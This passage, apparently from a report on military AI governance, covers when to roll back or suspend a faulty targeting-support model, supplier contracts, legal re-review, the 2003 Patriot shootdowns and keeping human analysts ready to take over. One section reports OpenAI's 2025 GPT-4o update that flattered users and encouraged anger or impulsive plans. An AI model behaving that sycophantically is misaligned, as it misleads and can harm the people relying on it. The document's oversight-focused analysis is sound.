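A commander may fall for the sunk cost fallacy and keep a failing tool because the unit has already spent so much on it. The money and training time can't be recovered whatever the commander decides, so only future results should count. A good test is whether the unit would accept the tool if a supplier offered it today with its current error rate in the current terrain. Someone who had no part in choosing the tool should present the case for replacing it, because the officer who recommended it has a reputation to protect.

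Commanders who wait for certainty rarely get it. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) explain in *When to retrain a machine learning model* why decisions about updating a model are hard even in civilian work. There are usually only a few recent examples, nobody knows how far the data will shift or what effect this will have, and it is hard to estimate how the expense of retraining compares with the losses from poor performance. They propose forecasting performance and taking account of the uncertainty instead of waiting for it to go away.

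Waiting can also lead to avoidable errors, and a commander can calculate how many. At 100 audits a day, checking another 1,000 marks takes 10 days. If version 2's old figure still held, the unit would make 300 avoidable wrong marks in that time. The commander can act on weaker evidence when the decision is easy to reverse, and keep collecting data afterwards.

A new model may be better on average but worse at the unit's own task, so the newest version is not necessarily the safest. A War on the Rocks article asked how operators could know that an updated language model was still as precise and accurate as the version they used before. They can't know without testing both, and a schedule that delivers new models within 30 days leaves little time for testing.

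*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) describes research in which updates that raised a model's accuracy could reduce the performance of people and AI working together, because the model no longer behaved as its users expected. Suppose analysts have learned to double-check version 2's marks near trees. If version 3 is reliable near trees but makes new mistakes at bus stops, they will spend their time checking the wrong places. Once they have adapted to version 3, rolling back to version 2 can cause the same problem.

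The opposite habit, rolling back whenever something looks wrong, also has drawbacks. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a system that put each retrained model through a trial and rolled it back if it did badly. When retraining took few resources, removing the trial and the rollback improved results on 11 of 13 data streams and worsened them on one. The trial had rejected many new models that would have performed better. The data came from civilian subjects such as airlines and the weather, and every error counted equally, so the result is weak evidence about strikes. But it is a good reason to compare the versions before assuming the old one is better.

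### A one-page decision record

A short written record makes these mistakes less likely. When the risk is major, JSP 936 already calls for teams to record why they chose AI over existing technology. The reasons for continuing to use a faulty system should be recorded too. The record should fit on one page, because a commander won't complete a longer one during an operation. The table shows a possible record for the restriction in the example.

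| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision, time and name | Stop using version 3 in the town and send the human team there. Continue with version 3 elsewhere. Commander, Tuesday 14:20 |
| Trigger | 10 of 100 audited marks were wrong, 6 of them from the town |
| Harm so far | Two wrong marks reached the target list, and officers removed both |
| Evidence on the cause | The unit entered the town four days ago. The last update was three weeks ago. The data feed passed its checks |
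| Comparison on the same cases | Of 200 cases from the town, both versions got 44 wrong, and each got 6 more wrong that the other got right |
| Options rejected | Rollback, because version 2 is no better in the town. Human team everywhere, because it would leave 800 cases a day undone |
| What nobody knows yet | The human team's error rate in the town, and how many vehicles version 3 misses elsewhere |
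| Who has been warned | The convoy commander knows that about 50 cases a day in the town will go unexamined |
| What would change the decision | More than 10% wrong outside the town, or a protected vehicle on the target list |
| Next review | Friday 14:20. Without a decision by then, version 3 stops everywhere |

People will be most tempted to leave out the entry on what nobody knows yet. It protects the commander from being judged in hindsight, because a later investigator can see which facts were missing at 14:20 on Tuesday. It also gives the AI officer a list of what to measure before Friday. JSP 936 supports recording these unknowns, because it requires risk owners who face considerable uncertainty to understand it and to communicate the risks to everyone involved in operating the system.

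Before any new results arrive, the commander should fill in the entry on what would change the decision, for the same reason that a unit sets its limits before first use.

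## Restoring an earlier model

If a comparison shows that the update to version 3 caused the errors, the commander will probably want version 2 back. This may be harder than operators expect, because the programme office has to recreate everything version 2 ran with, and some of it may have changed or disappeared since.

### What to keep

| What to keep | Why version 2 needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Retraining on the same data usually produces a slightly different model |
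| Settings, such as the lowest confidence score that produces a mark | A wrong setting can flood analysts with marks or hide most of them |
| Prompts, if the system includes a language model | The same model can behave very differently under new instructions |
| Tools, meaning other programs the model uses, such as a map search | A newer map service may return answers in a form the old model can't read |
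| Data formats | A new camera may send images at a size or in a colour order that version 2 misreads |
| Test results and known faults | The commander needs to know where version 2 works and why the unit stopped using it |
| Security approval | Without it, network staff may refuse to connect version 2 |

For each file, the programme office should also save a checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so that it can later prove the copy is intact. The unit should keep one copy on its own equipment, because the network may be down when the unit needs the files.

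Since 8 September 2026, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction that covers nearly all the department's operational software, has required developers to provide "rollback/recovery mechanisms". Staff must also keep an inventory of commercial software, with versions and end-of-support dates. The instruction doesn't specify how quickly a rollback should work or how many old versions to keep. Its rule on recording models and datasets applies to AI that programmers use to write or test software, so a programme could follow it without keeping a full record of the model inside its own product.

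Teams also lose old versions by clearing them out too soon. CDAO asks teams to plan how they will handle a retired system's hardware, software and data so that nobody repurposes them harmfully. That is sensible, but a team that deletes version 2 on the day version 3 arrives has nothing to restore. The team should keep version 2 until version 3 has worked in the conditions the unit expects to meet, including winter.

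A stored copy of an earlier model may not start if nobody has run it for months. Every few months, the programme office should restore version 2 on a spare computer, run the planted test cases, and check that it produces the same marks as it did at acceptance. The unit's limits document should list the time this takes as the start-up time.

### Carrying out the rollback

The programme office first freezes all other changes. If someone updates the maps or adjusts the cameras during the rollback, nobody will know which change made the marks better or worse. Urgent security repairs can be an exception if someone records them. The office also saves version 3 exactly as it is, as evidence and in case the unit needs to go back to it.

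The office then chooses which version to restore. It usually chooses the most recent one, but it might have withdrawn that version for a fault that matters more in the present mission. An older version that did well in similar terrain could be better, although older versions are less likely to work with the current cameras and software.

The unit will have compared the two models on recent verified cases before deciding to roll back. The restored version then has to pass a test on the same cases with the settings, software and data connections it will use in operation. Testers should count misses as well as false identifications.

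Next, version 2 runs in parallel on live video for a few hours, with its marks hidden from analysts. This can expose faults that tests on saved images miss. If version 2 marks nothing all morning while the parallel human team finds 40 vehicles, the feed is probably reaching it in the wrong format.

#### Switching a few units first

If the parallel run goes well, a few units switch while the rest wait. The programme office can estimate how many extra errors the wait is likely to cause. Suppose 20 units use the tool, each with 1,000 marks a day. As in the earlier example, version 3 gets 10% wrong and version 2 should get 7% wrong. All these figures are invented.

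If two units try version 2 for a day, the other 18 make 30 more wrong marks each than they would have made with it, or 540 in total. But version 2 might have a hidden fault that makes 40% of its marks wrong. Switching everyone at once would then add 300 wrong marks a day in each of those 18 units, or 5,400. The trial is worthwhile if the probability of a hidden fault, p, satisfies:

5,400 × p > 540 × (1 − p)

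This is true when p is above about 9%. p may be lower for a version that the office restored successfully last month, and switching everyone at once could then be reasonable. A trial is better for a version that nobody has run for a year.

The trial can be short, because a fault this large shows up quickly. The AI officer could audit the first 20 marks and stop if four or more are wrong. That rule would catch a 40% error rate about 98% of the time, and would wrongly stop a version with a 7% error rate about one time in 20. It would often miss a rise to 10%, so normal audits have to continue.

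As the remaining units switch, each one uses the checksum and a few test images to confirm which version it is actually running, because sending the earlier model to every unit doesn't guarantee that every unit is running it.

Users need a short notice before their first shift with the restored version. It should cover where version 2 makes different mistakes, which checks to resume, and which features are no longer available. A confidence score of 0.8 may mean something different in each version, so any rule based on scores needs checking. The version number should stay visible on the screen for analysts who missed the notice.

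#### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

A rollback takes time even for a company that controls its own service. OpenAI described one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people and could encourage their anger or impulsive plans.

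By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

OpenAI still had the old version, ran the service centrally and didn't need users to install anything. A military programme with copies on field laptops will probably need longer, and its units need a safe way to work in the meantime. OpenAI's quick change to the instructions is a useful precedent. For the vehicle-marking tool, the equivalent could be to stop marks from reaching the target list while the office prepares version 2.

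The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. Testers of a restored model should be able to record similar doubts and have someone investigate them, even if all the scores are good.

### How a rollback can make things worse

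Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, explained the causes in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to certain orders, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept sending orders to the market without detecting that it had already filled the customers' orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

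Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders with the flag kept arriving, so the old function started on those servers too, which made the problem worse. The regulator also found that Knight lacked adequate written procedures for such an incident, and that its technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading.

Knight's staff should have stopped the orders before looking for the cause. They also needed to know how the old code would treat the new orders. An earlier version of the vehicle-marking tool could misread new data in the same way. Suppose a data field meant "send to the target list" in version 2 but means "clear image" in version 3. If the office restores version 2 without changing the data feed, every clear image could go to the target list. Testing version 2 only on old data would not reveal this.

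#### Lost security fixes

Restoring an old version may bring back security holes that engineers have since closed. The safest remedy is often to run version 2's weights inside version 3's repaired software. Nobody has used that combination before, so it needs its own test, even though each part worked separately.

It is better to keep the reserve version secure the whole time it is in storage. Department of Defense guidance on the cybersecurity of AI systems covers their development, sustainment and disposal. Under the new software instruction, suppliers must report critical vulnerabilities as a condition of continued use. A programme office should make sure that these reports also cover the stored version. If a repair would take too long during an emergency, the office could run version 2 on an isolated network, though its maps and intelligence would then be updated more slowly.

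#### Units out of contact

Jamming, distance or radio silence can keep some units on version 3 for days after the others have switched back to version 2. Headquarters may then receive two marks for one vehicle, a "truck" from version 2 and an "armoured vehicle" from version 3, and count them as two vehicles. Each mark should carry the number of the version that produced it, and headquarters should keep applying the extra checks to marks from any unit that hasn't confirmed the switch.

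Units that expect to lose contact could carry version 2, along with written authority to restore it if their own audit results exceed a limit. This is safer than a timer that disables version 3, because a timer could leave an isolated unit with no system. When a unit reconnects, it should report which version it is using before its marks enter the common picture.

#### An enemy who knows version 2

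Enemy troops may have spent months learning which nets and decoys fooled version 2. If the office replaced version 2 for that reason, enemy troops may still have the nets. They could also try to force a rollback by making version 3 look unreliable. Testers should therefore include the tricks known to fool version 2 in their recent cases, and the unit should not announce which version it is using. If the old tricks still work, the unit could limit version 2 to places where a second sensor covers the same ground.

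### Whether the supplier still has the old version

A unit that holds a working copy of version 2 can restore it without the supplier's permission or servers, unless the contract or software prevents this. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can retire it or change it without changing its name. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it released GPT-5. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days after complaints, but a unit in the middle of an operation can't rely on a supplier to reverse such a decision.

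The Pentagon's buying rules favour replacing old models. Meeting the 30-day deadline for new models is to be "a primary procurement criterion", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to offer GPT-4 on its top-secret government cloud. A supplier that has to keep delivering new models has little reason to maintain old ones unless someone pays, although the criterion doesn't require units to discard them. But the strategy also asks for systems with replaceable parts. A unit that can easily insert a new model can usually put the old one back too, provided that the connections stay the same.

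#### What NSPM-11 requires

The president's June 2026 memorandum is more helpful to a unit that wants stability. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company is able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable, degrade, materially modify or prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations reads this as a ban on "kill switches".

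The wording covers what a company is able to do, so a promise not to use that ability may not be enough. A supplier that hosts a model on its own servers can always switch it off. On a strict reading, important systems would therefore have to run on government-controlled computers. The reference to "contractual clauses" suggests that the White House will accept less, but the public text doesn't settle this.

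It is also unclear whether the clause protects an earlier model kept in reserve. If every unit has moved to version 3, a supplier could argue that nobody depends on version 2 and delete it. The memorandum does not define a material modification either. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the rule as covering any modification made without prior approval, which is stricter than the memorandum.

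Agencies can end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can also grant exceptions for up to a year when they need the supplier. Ending a contract may deter the next company, but it doesn't bring back a deleted model, and it could cost the unit version 3 as well. The contract therefore has to secure the following before the unit needs them:

- a complete copy of each accepted version, held by the government or by an independent third party, with the right to run it
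- a fixed name for each version, and no changes behind that name without approval
- enough notice before retirement to test a replacement, with the old version available until one passes
- the settings, hidden prompts, test results and known faults
- security repairs for one earlier version as well as the current one
- engineers who must respond within a stated time during a rollback
- the unit's data and logs in a format that other software can read.

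The September instruction supports some of this. It requires enough intellectual property and data rights for the department to operate, maintain and modify its software over the long term. It also recommends that contracts for hosted software include data export and help with leaving the supplier. It doesn't mention model weights, so a contracting officer should name them in the contract.

#### Why suppliers limit old versions

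Suppliers have good reasons to resist keeping every model available. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but a unit would still need computers, software and engineers to use them.

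Copies outside the supplier's control are also easier to steal, and a thief could use them to build a rival product or look for weaknesses. An old model may lack protections against misuse that the supplier has since added. The supplier may fear blame for a fault it has already fixed in the newer version. If every change needs government approval, an urgent security repair could be delayed.

These concerns justify limits on the unit's demands. A contract could require the supplier to keep one earlier version for a year instead of every version forever, allow the supplier to hold it in storage if they can have it running within a few hours, and approve certain emergency repairs in advance. The government should pay for this, because a supplier is likely to neglect a standby service that brings in no money. A government-held copy is worth the added risk of theft for a tool used in targeting,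 but probably not for one that drafts routine letters.

### When a version needs new approval

Restoring a model doesn't automatically restore its permission to operate. The vehicle-marking tool falls outside Directive 3000.09, but the same kind of recognition model could be part of an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. The table shows how the directive's current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to such a weapon.

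| Situation | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| The approved earlier version returns to the same mission and conditions | The existing senior approval should cover it |
| The earlier version returns, but the enemy or terrain has changed | A new senior review, if the difference is substantial and outside the earlier approval |
| The old model runs inside newer software | Appropriate testing to make sure critical safety features still work |
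| Engineers retrain or correct the model | The same testing and a legal review of the modification, plus a new senior review if the difference is substantial |
| Nothing has changed, but the unit has found an old flaw | No explicit requirement for a new senior review |

Restoring an earlier model could require a new review even if its files haven't changed since it was approved, for example if the enemy has learned to fool it. Commanders could miss this if they assume the original approval still applies.

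"Substantially" is a matter of judgement, and there is little public evidence of how officials apply it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review (Human Rights Watch, 2023), though that may have changed since. Programme staff who are unsure can ask the service or command responsible for the programme to seek advice from the directive's working group. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

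Good preparation makes a long gap less likely. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A programme could use the same review to seek approval for a named earlier version and for the conditions under which units may restore it.

#### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has its own legal reviews, which under Directive 3000.09 also cover modifications.

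States differ on when they review a weapon again. Kwik (2025) notes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that Australia reviews adaptations and modifications of existing weapons, and Britain reviews any change in a system's use or capability. Belgium goes further and re-evaluates a weapon when relevant new information appears after the original review. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support systems count as means or methods of warfare, so some states may never review a tool like the vehicle marker.

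Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that new knowledge about a system should reopen its review even if the system hasn't changed. He imagines drones that mistake civilians for targets when a traditional clothing pattern appears at one particular angle. Testers had checked the usual local clothing but not that angle. Because the flaw was there from the start, a rule that requires a second review only when a weapon is modified would not cover this case.

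His proposal has two parts. First, legal approval stays provisional, and reviewers collect data from deployments and revise their conclusions. They might, for example, ban the drones in regions where the pattern is common. Second, the people using a system monitor its effects on civilians and act on what they learn, because an institutional review could take longer than the month in which his imagined drones killed several people.

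Kwik presents this as good practice, not existing law. His cases are hypothetical, and the continuous data collection would burden small armed forces. Some lawyers may also dislike approving a weapon while admitting that later evidence could show it to be unlawful, but such evidence could also emerge after a final approval, when it would be easier to ignore. His argument is especially relevant to rollbacks, because the unit usually knows more about version 2's faults than reviewers did when they first approved it, and whoever approves its return should have that information.

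Under the Pentagon's counter-drone memo, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the required information, according to ExecutiveGov. Officials must also use existing documents when another organisation has already cleared a configuration. Both rules could help a unit restore a known version quickly. But the memo's limit on repeat safety reviews could block the review Kwik wants, because discovering an existing flaw is arguably not a material change. These details come from the September version of the memo, which predates the correction Vincent reported.

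### Returning the corrected model to service

While the unit works with version 2, engineers may correct version 3 and produce version 4. The pressure to accept it will be strong, particularly if the older version is slower or lacks a feature that people like. The commander should return the corrected model to full use only when:

- investigators can explain the fault and reproduce it, and the correction removes it
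- the model passes on the saved errors, on older cases that version 3 handled well, and on new cases from the current terrain
- it has run on live data beside version 2 without causing new problems
- the programme office has all the necessary approvals, and the independent tester has reported
- users know what has changed
- version 2 is still ready to take over.

The new cases matter most. Engineers may have trained version 4 on the images that exposed the fault, in which case a good score on those images shows little. The tester should collect fresh images and keep them from the developers. A reasonable rule would be to check 200 fresh marks and accept at most 12 errors. A tool with a true error rate at the 10% limit would pass about 3% of the time, while one with a 5% error rate would pass about 80% of the time. A separate test has to cover misses.

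If nobody can reproduce the fault, the commander could allow a limited return, such as two units with a person checking every mark, but should record that the cause is unknown. An unexplained fault may come back when the weather or software changes.

After the tests, version 4 should return to service a few units at a time, as version 2 did. The unit AI officer could double the audits for the first two weeks and lower the error rate that triggers a suspension. If the model's error rate crosses that limit, the unit goes back to version 2 without a new debate, because the commander has already agreed to this in writing. Once the trial ends, the programme office can lift the freeze on other changes, one change at a time.

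## Returning the task to people

When no earlier model works well enough, people have to do the job themselves. In the vehicle-marking example, the human team makes 200 marks a day and gets 4% of them wrong. These figures are invented, and they apply only if the team still exists, can open the drone video without the tool, and has practised recently. A unit that reassigned its analysts when the tool arrived does not have this option, even if its plans include it.

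Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) argues that commanders need to know in advance who may suspend an AI system, how to return to manual processes without interrupting the mission, and which backup procedures they can use. Otherwise they may fail to act, or may switch off more than they need to.

### How much to hand back

The most complete way to return a task to people is to switch the AI off and have them do all of it. This suits a fault that nobody understands. But the tool's old marks may still be on the map, and another program may be using them to decide which video the analysts watch first. If so, the analysts are still relying on the faulty tool without knowing it. The unit should flag or remove the old marks and put the video in an order that doesn't depend on them.

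The unit can also keep the AI as a second opinion. To guard against automation bias, an analyst examines the video and saves a judgement before the software shows the AI's answer. If the analyst and the AI disagree, another analyst reviews the video.

Suppose analysts are wrong in 4% of 200 daily cases, the tool is wrong in 10%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 cases a day. If a second analyst settles all of these correctly, about one error a day remains, compared with eight when analysts work without the tool. The improvement in practice would be smaller, because a good decoy can fool both the analyst and the tool. This arrangement also saves no time, since people still examine every case.

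A third possibility is to keep the AI for some kinds of target and give the rest to people. This preserves more of the AI's speed, but someone has to decide which kind each target is. The US Army adopted a rule of this type for its Patriot air defence system after Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

### The two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies a target and recommends what to do, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews, its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles. The Army originally advised against using it, but came to rely on it after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

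#### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, and they blamed a failure in the aircraft's identification equipment, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry also thought this equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't display. But the board found several other contributory factors, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident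 to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out:

- Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending aircraft could fit them.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.
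- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
- The planners who set the aircraft's route had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

According to the board, the crew launched the missile themselves, so having a person make the decision did not prevent the mistake. The crew had little evidence beyond the system's classification. The Tornado was the second of a pair, and the first aircraft's identification equipment was working, according to The Cove. A crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to overrule the computer.

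The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The board's figure is probably more reliable because the board had witness statements from both countries. A minute might have been enough to call headquarters if the crew had had a direct line.

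#### The F/A-18

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made them ready.

Under this arrangement, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a missile that did not exist, struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

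A later study that Brookings cites gives a different account of the error, in which the operator approved a recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The two accounts may be compatible if the study counts the order to ready the launchers as the approval. Either way, the second look added a pause but no new evidence.

An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The officer should have known which mode the batteries were in, but the Army had also improvised a safeguard that depended on everyone remembering a hidden setting.

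After this second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. It reduced the risk of another such shootdown, but the Air Force provided no other way to deal with the missiles. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

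#### Four thousand friendly flights for every enemy missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defence, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. But coalition aircraft also made roughly 4,000 flights for every enemy missile.

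American Patriot crews fired on targets 11 times, and two of those engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The share was that high partly because there were few enemy missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements.

The Defense Science Board called for giving operators more control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted the friend-or-foe system fixed. Exercises had shown many times that the system performed poorly, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to repair it.

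### The rule for aircraft and missiles

The Army's air defence manual, which Brookings quotes, later allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews could engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in either mode, but typically used the automatic one.

"Manual" here still leaves much of the work to the computer, which finds and tracks the targets. The operator makes the final decision, but often bases it on the computer's identification. That decision is less independent than one where the operator forms a judgement first and uses the AI as a second opinion.

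Dividing engagements by target type makes sense in principle, because a ballistic missile leaves little time for thought and an aircraft may have a friendly crew. But Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so it could still have engaged both automatically under the later rule. The rule alone would not have saved either aircraft, although better training, identification and software might have.

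A unit that returns only some target types to human control needs a way to identify the type without the system it distrusts. The U.S. Army (2020) describes ground stations that pass on satellite warnings of ballistic missiles in near real time. A crew could require such a warning before allowing automatic fire, and that check might have exposed the false track in the F/A-18 case. The crew would also need a rule for when the battery loses communications and can't receive warnings.

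The same manual defines an order called "engage hold", which stops the system from automatically engaging one particular target. This is safer than putting every launcher on standby because the crew can protect an aircraft whose identity is in doubt and still fire at a missile, but someone has to notice the aircraft in time.

#### Whether the rule still stands

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), the Army stopped using Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly fire, although the system still has it. If so, a person now approves every shot, including those at ballistic missiles.

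That policy is stricter than the one Brookings described, and it is hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that ballistic missile defence needs more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides. The Congressional Research Service also drew on a defence publisher and an advocacy group for its description of Patriot. The U.S. Army (2025) has issued a new edition of its manual, but its requirements are unclear. The ban on automatic fire at aircraft therefore seems to stand, but the practice for ballistic missiles is uncertain.

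The threat has changed too. The Army command responsible for air defence in the Middle East has shot down more than 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones in 14 months, according to Aviation Week. A division of work between people and machines that suited a threat of nine missiles in 30 days may not suit a large mixed attack, so the Army should review it whenever the balance of friendly and enemy traffic changes.

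### Losing the skill

People who have worked with AI for a while may do worse without it than they did before they started using it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search live video of the bowel for growths that could become cancerous. AI can draw boxes around suspicious areas, much as the vehicle-marking tool does.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

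But the study was observational, so something else may have changed when the doctors began using AI. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors busier or more tired. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it, which suggests that the patients or working conditions may have differed between the two periods.

The colonoscopy result partly carries over to image analysts, because both jobs involve searching video for something easy to miss. If the same proportional fall applied to a human team that used to find 192 vehicles a day, it would find about 151. That figure is a reason to test the team rather than a forecast, because the jobs also differ. Colonoscopy depends on how the doctor handles the instrument, and the growths are not deliberately hidden, as military vehicles may be. The doctors had each done more than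 2,000 examinations before the study, whereas a young analyst may never have worked without AI and so may have no earlier skill to recover.

The military evidence is older and less exact. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing that year stated that some of the skills Patriot officers needed to follow the air battle had "atrophied". The briefing attributed this to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. This shows that crews can lose a skill they don't practise, but not that automation caused the loss.

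The Army had also cut training and crew experience after 1991. Hawley reported in 2007 that Army investigators criticised training based on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Crews had learned a routine that helped them little when the computer was wrong.

Restoring these skills proved difficult. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a new command arrangement meant to correct the problems of 2003. Training had fallen behind before the test, and friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still too frequent. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He had worked on this for decades and had long argued for better training, but the Defense Science Board had reached similar conclusions.

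The Pentagon's toolkit instructs teams to watch for lost skill, but they must decide for themselves how much skill is enough and how to test it.

### Preparing people to take over

#### Minimum staffing

A unit can calculate how many people it needs:

analysts needed = cases a day ÷ (cases per analyst × share available)

If each analyst can examine 25 cases a shift and 80% of analysts are available on a normal day, a unit needs 10 analysts on staff to cover 200 cases. With eight on staff, it can cover only 160. These figures are invented, but a unit can measure real ones in a drill.

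The unit should count towards the minimum only people who have recently passed a test without the tool and who wouldn't be needed for another essential job during a reversion, such as running the radios. If too few people qualify, the commander should report human reversion as unavailable, just as the unit would report a broken vehicle. Headquarters can then send more people or reduce the work that depends on the AI. The 20-person targeting staff that now does the work of 2,000 would need this warning well before a fault.

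#### Drills with the AI off

A good drill lasts at least a full shift, because analysts can probably manage for an hour on concentration alone. It should include a few surprises, such as a bus with unusual markings, a missing map or a broken link to headquarters. Some drills should be unannounced. The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", according to Hawley.

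Drills also have to cover the orders that change the system's mode. After the F/A-18 case, no unit should use a phrase that a person understands as "prepare" but that permits the machine to fire. The person who receives the order should repeat it and read out the system's current mode before touching anything.

Each drill should use images with known contents, so the unit can measure what its analysts miss. If the images contain 100 vehicles, a drop in the detection rate from 80% to 60% would usually be obvious. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 vehicles per test, so the unit should combine results over several months before reacting to small changes.

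There is no good evidence on how often people need this practice. A unit could start with one shift a month and add more if scores fall. Analysts who take turns on the parallel team that checks the tool's misses already get some practice.

Simulators help, but Hawley warns that they can't easily reproduce the extreme situations in which people most need to step in. The Army also moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Extra drills won't solve that problem if operators leave a few months after doing them.

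#### Access to the raw data

People can't replace the tool if they see only what it selected. The analysts need all the original video, and viewing software that keeps working when the tool's server is off. They also need maps, intelligence reports and a direct line to other units. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a person ready to decide but lacked much of this.

The unit should check access during each drill, because passwords expire and video formats change. It should also keep recent unmarked video. If the tool saves only the images it marks, the analysts taking over at noon can't search for vehicles it missed that morning.

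#### A slower schedule

If 1,000 cases arrive each day and the team can examine 200, 2,400 will be unexamined after three days. Many of the vehicles in those cases will have moved, so working through the backlog in order would waste time. The team should cover the agreed priority areas and drop cases that are too old to matter.

Higher headquarters should approve a slower targeting schedule in advance. Otherwise, a commander who still has to produce the usual number of targets may be tempted to use the tool's old marks or shorten the checks. The schedule should base the number of targets on how many the team can verify, and specify who can authorise an exception.

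#### The time to switch

A unit should time the handover to people, from the order until they are working at their tested speed and accuracy. The table gives invented results for an example drill.

| Stage | Time after the order |
|---|---|
| Every operator has stopped using the tool | 5 minutes |
| Staff have flagged its marks on the map and target list | 20 minutes |
| Analysts are at their desks with the raw video | 45 minutes |
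| They have finished the first case | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| They have reached their normal speed and accuracy | 3 hours |

If cases arrive evenly, about 125 come in during those three hours. Anyone who relies on the marks should know about this gap. The last stage can take the longest because people need time to understand what is happening.

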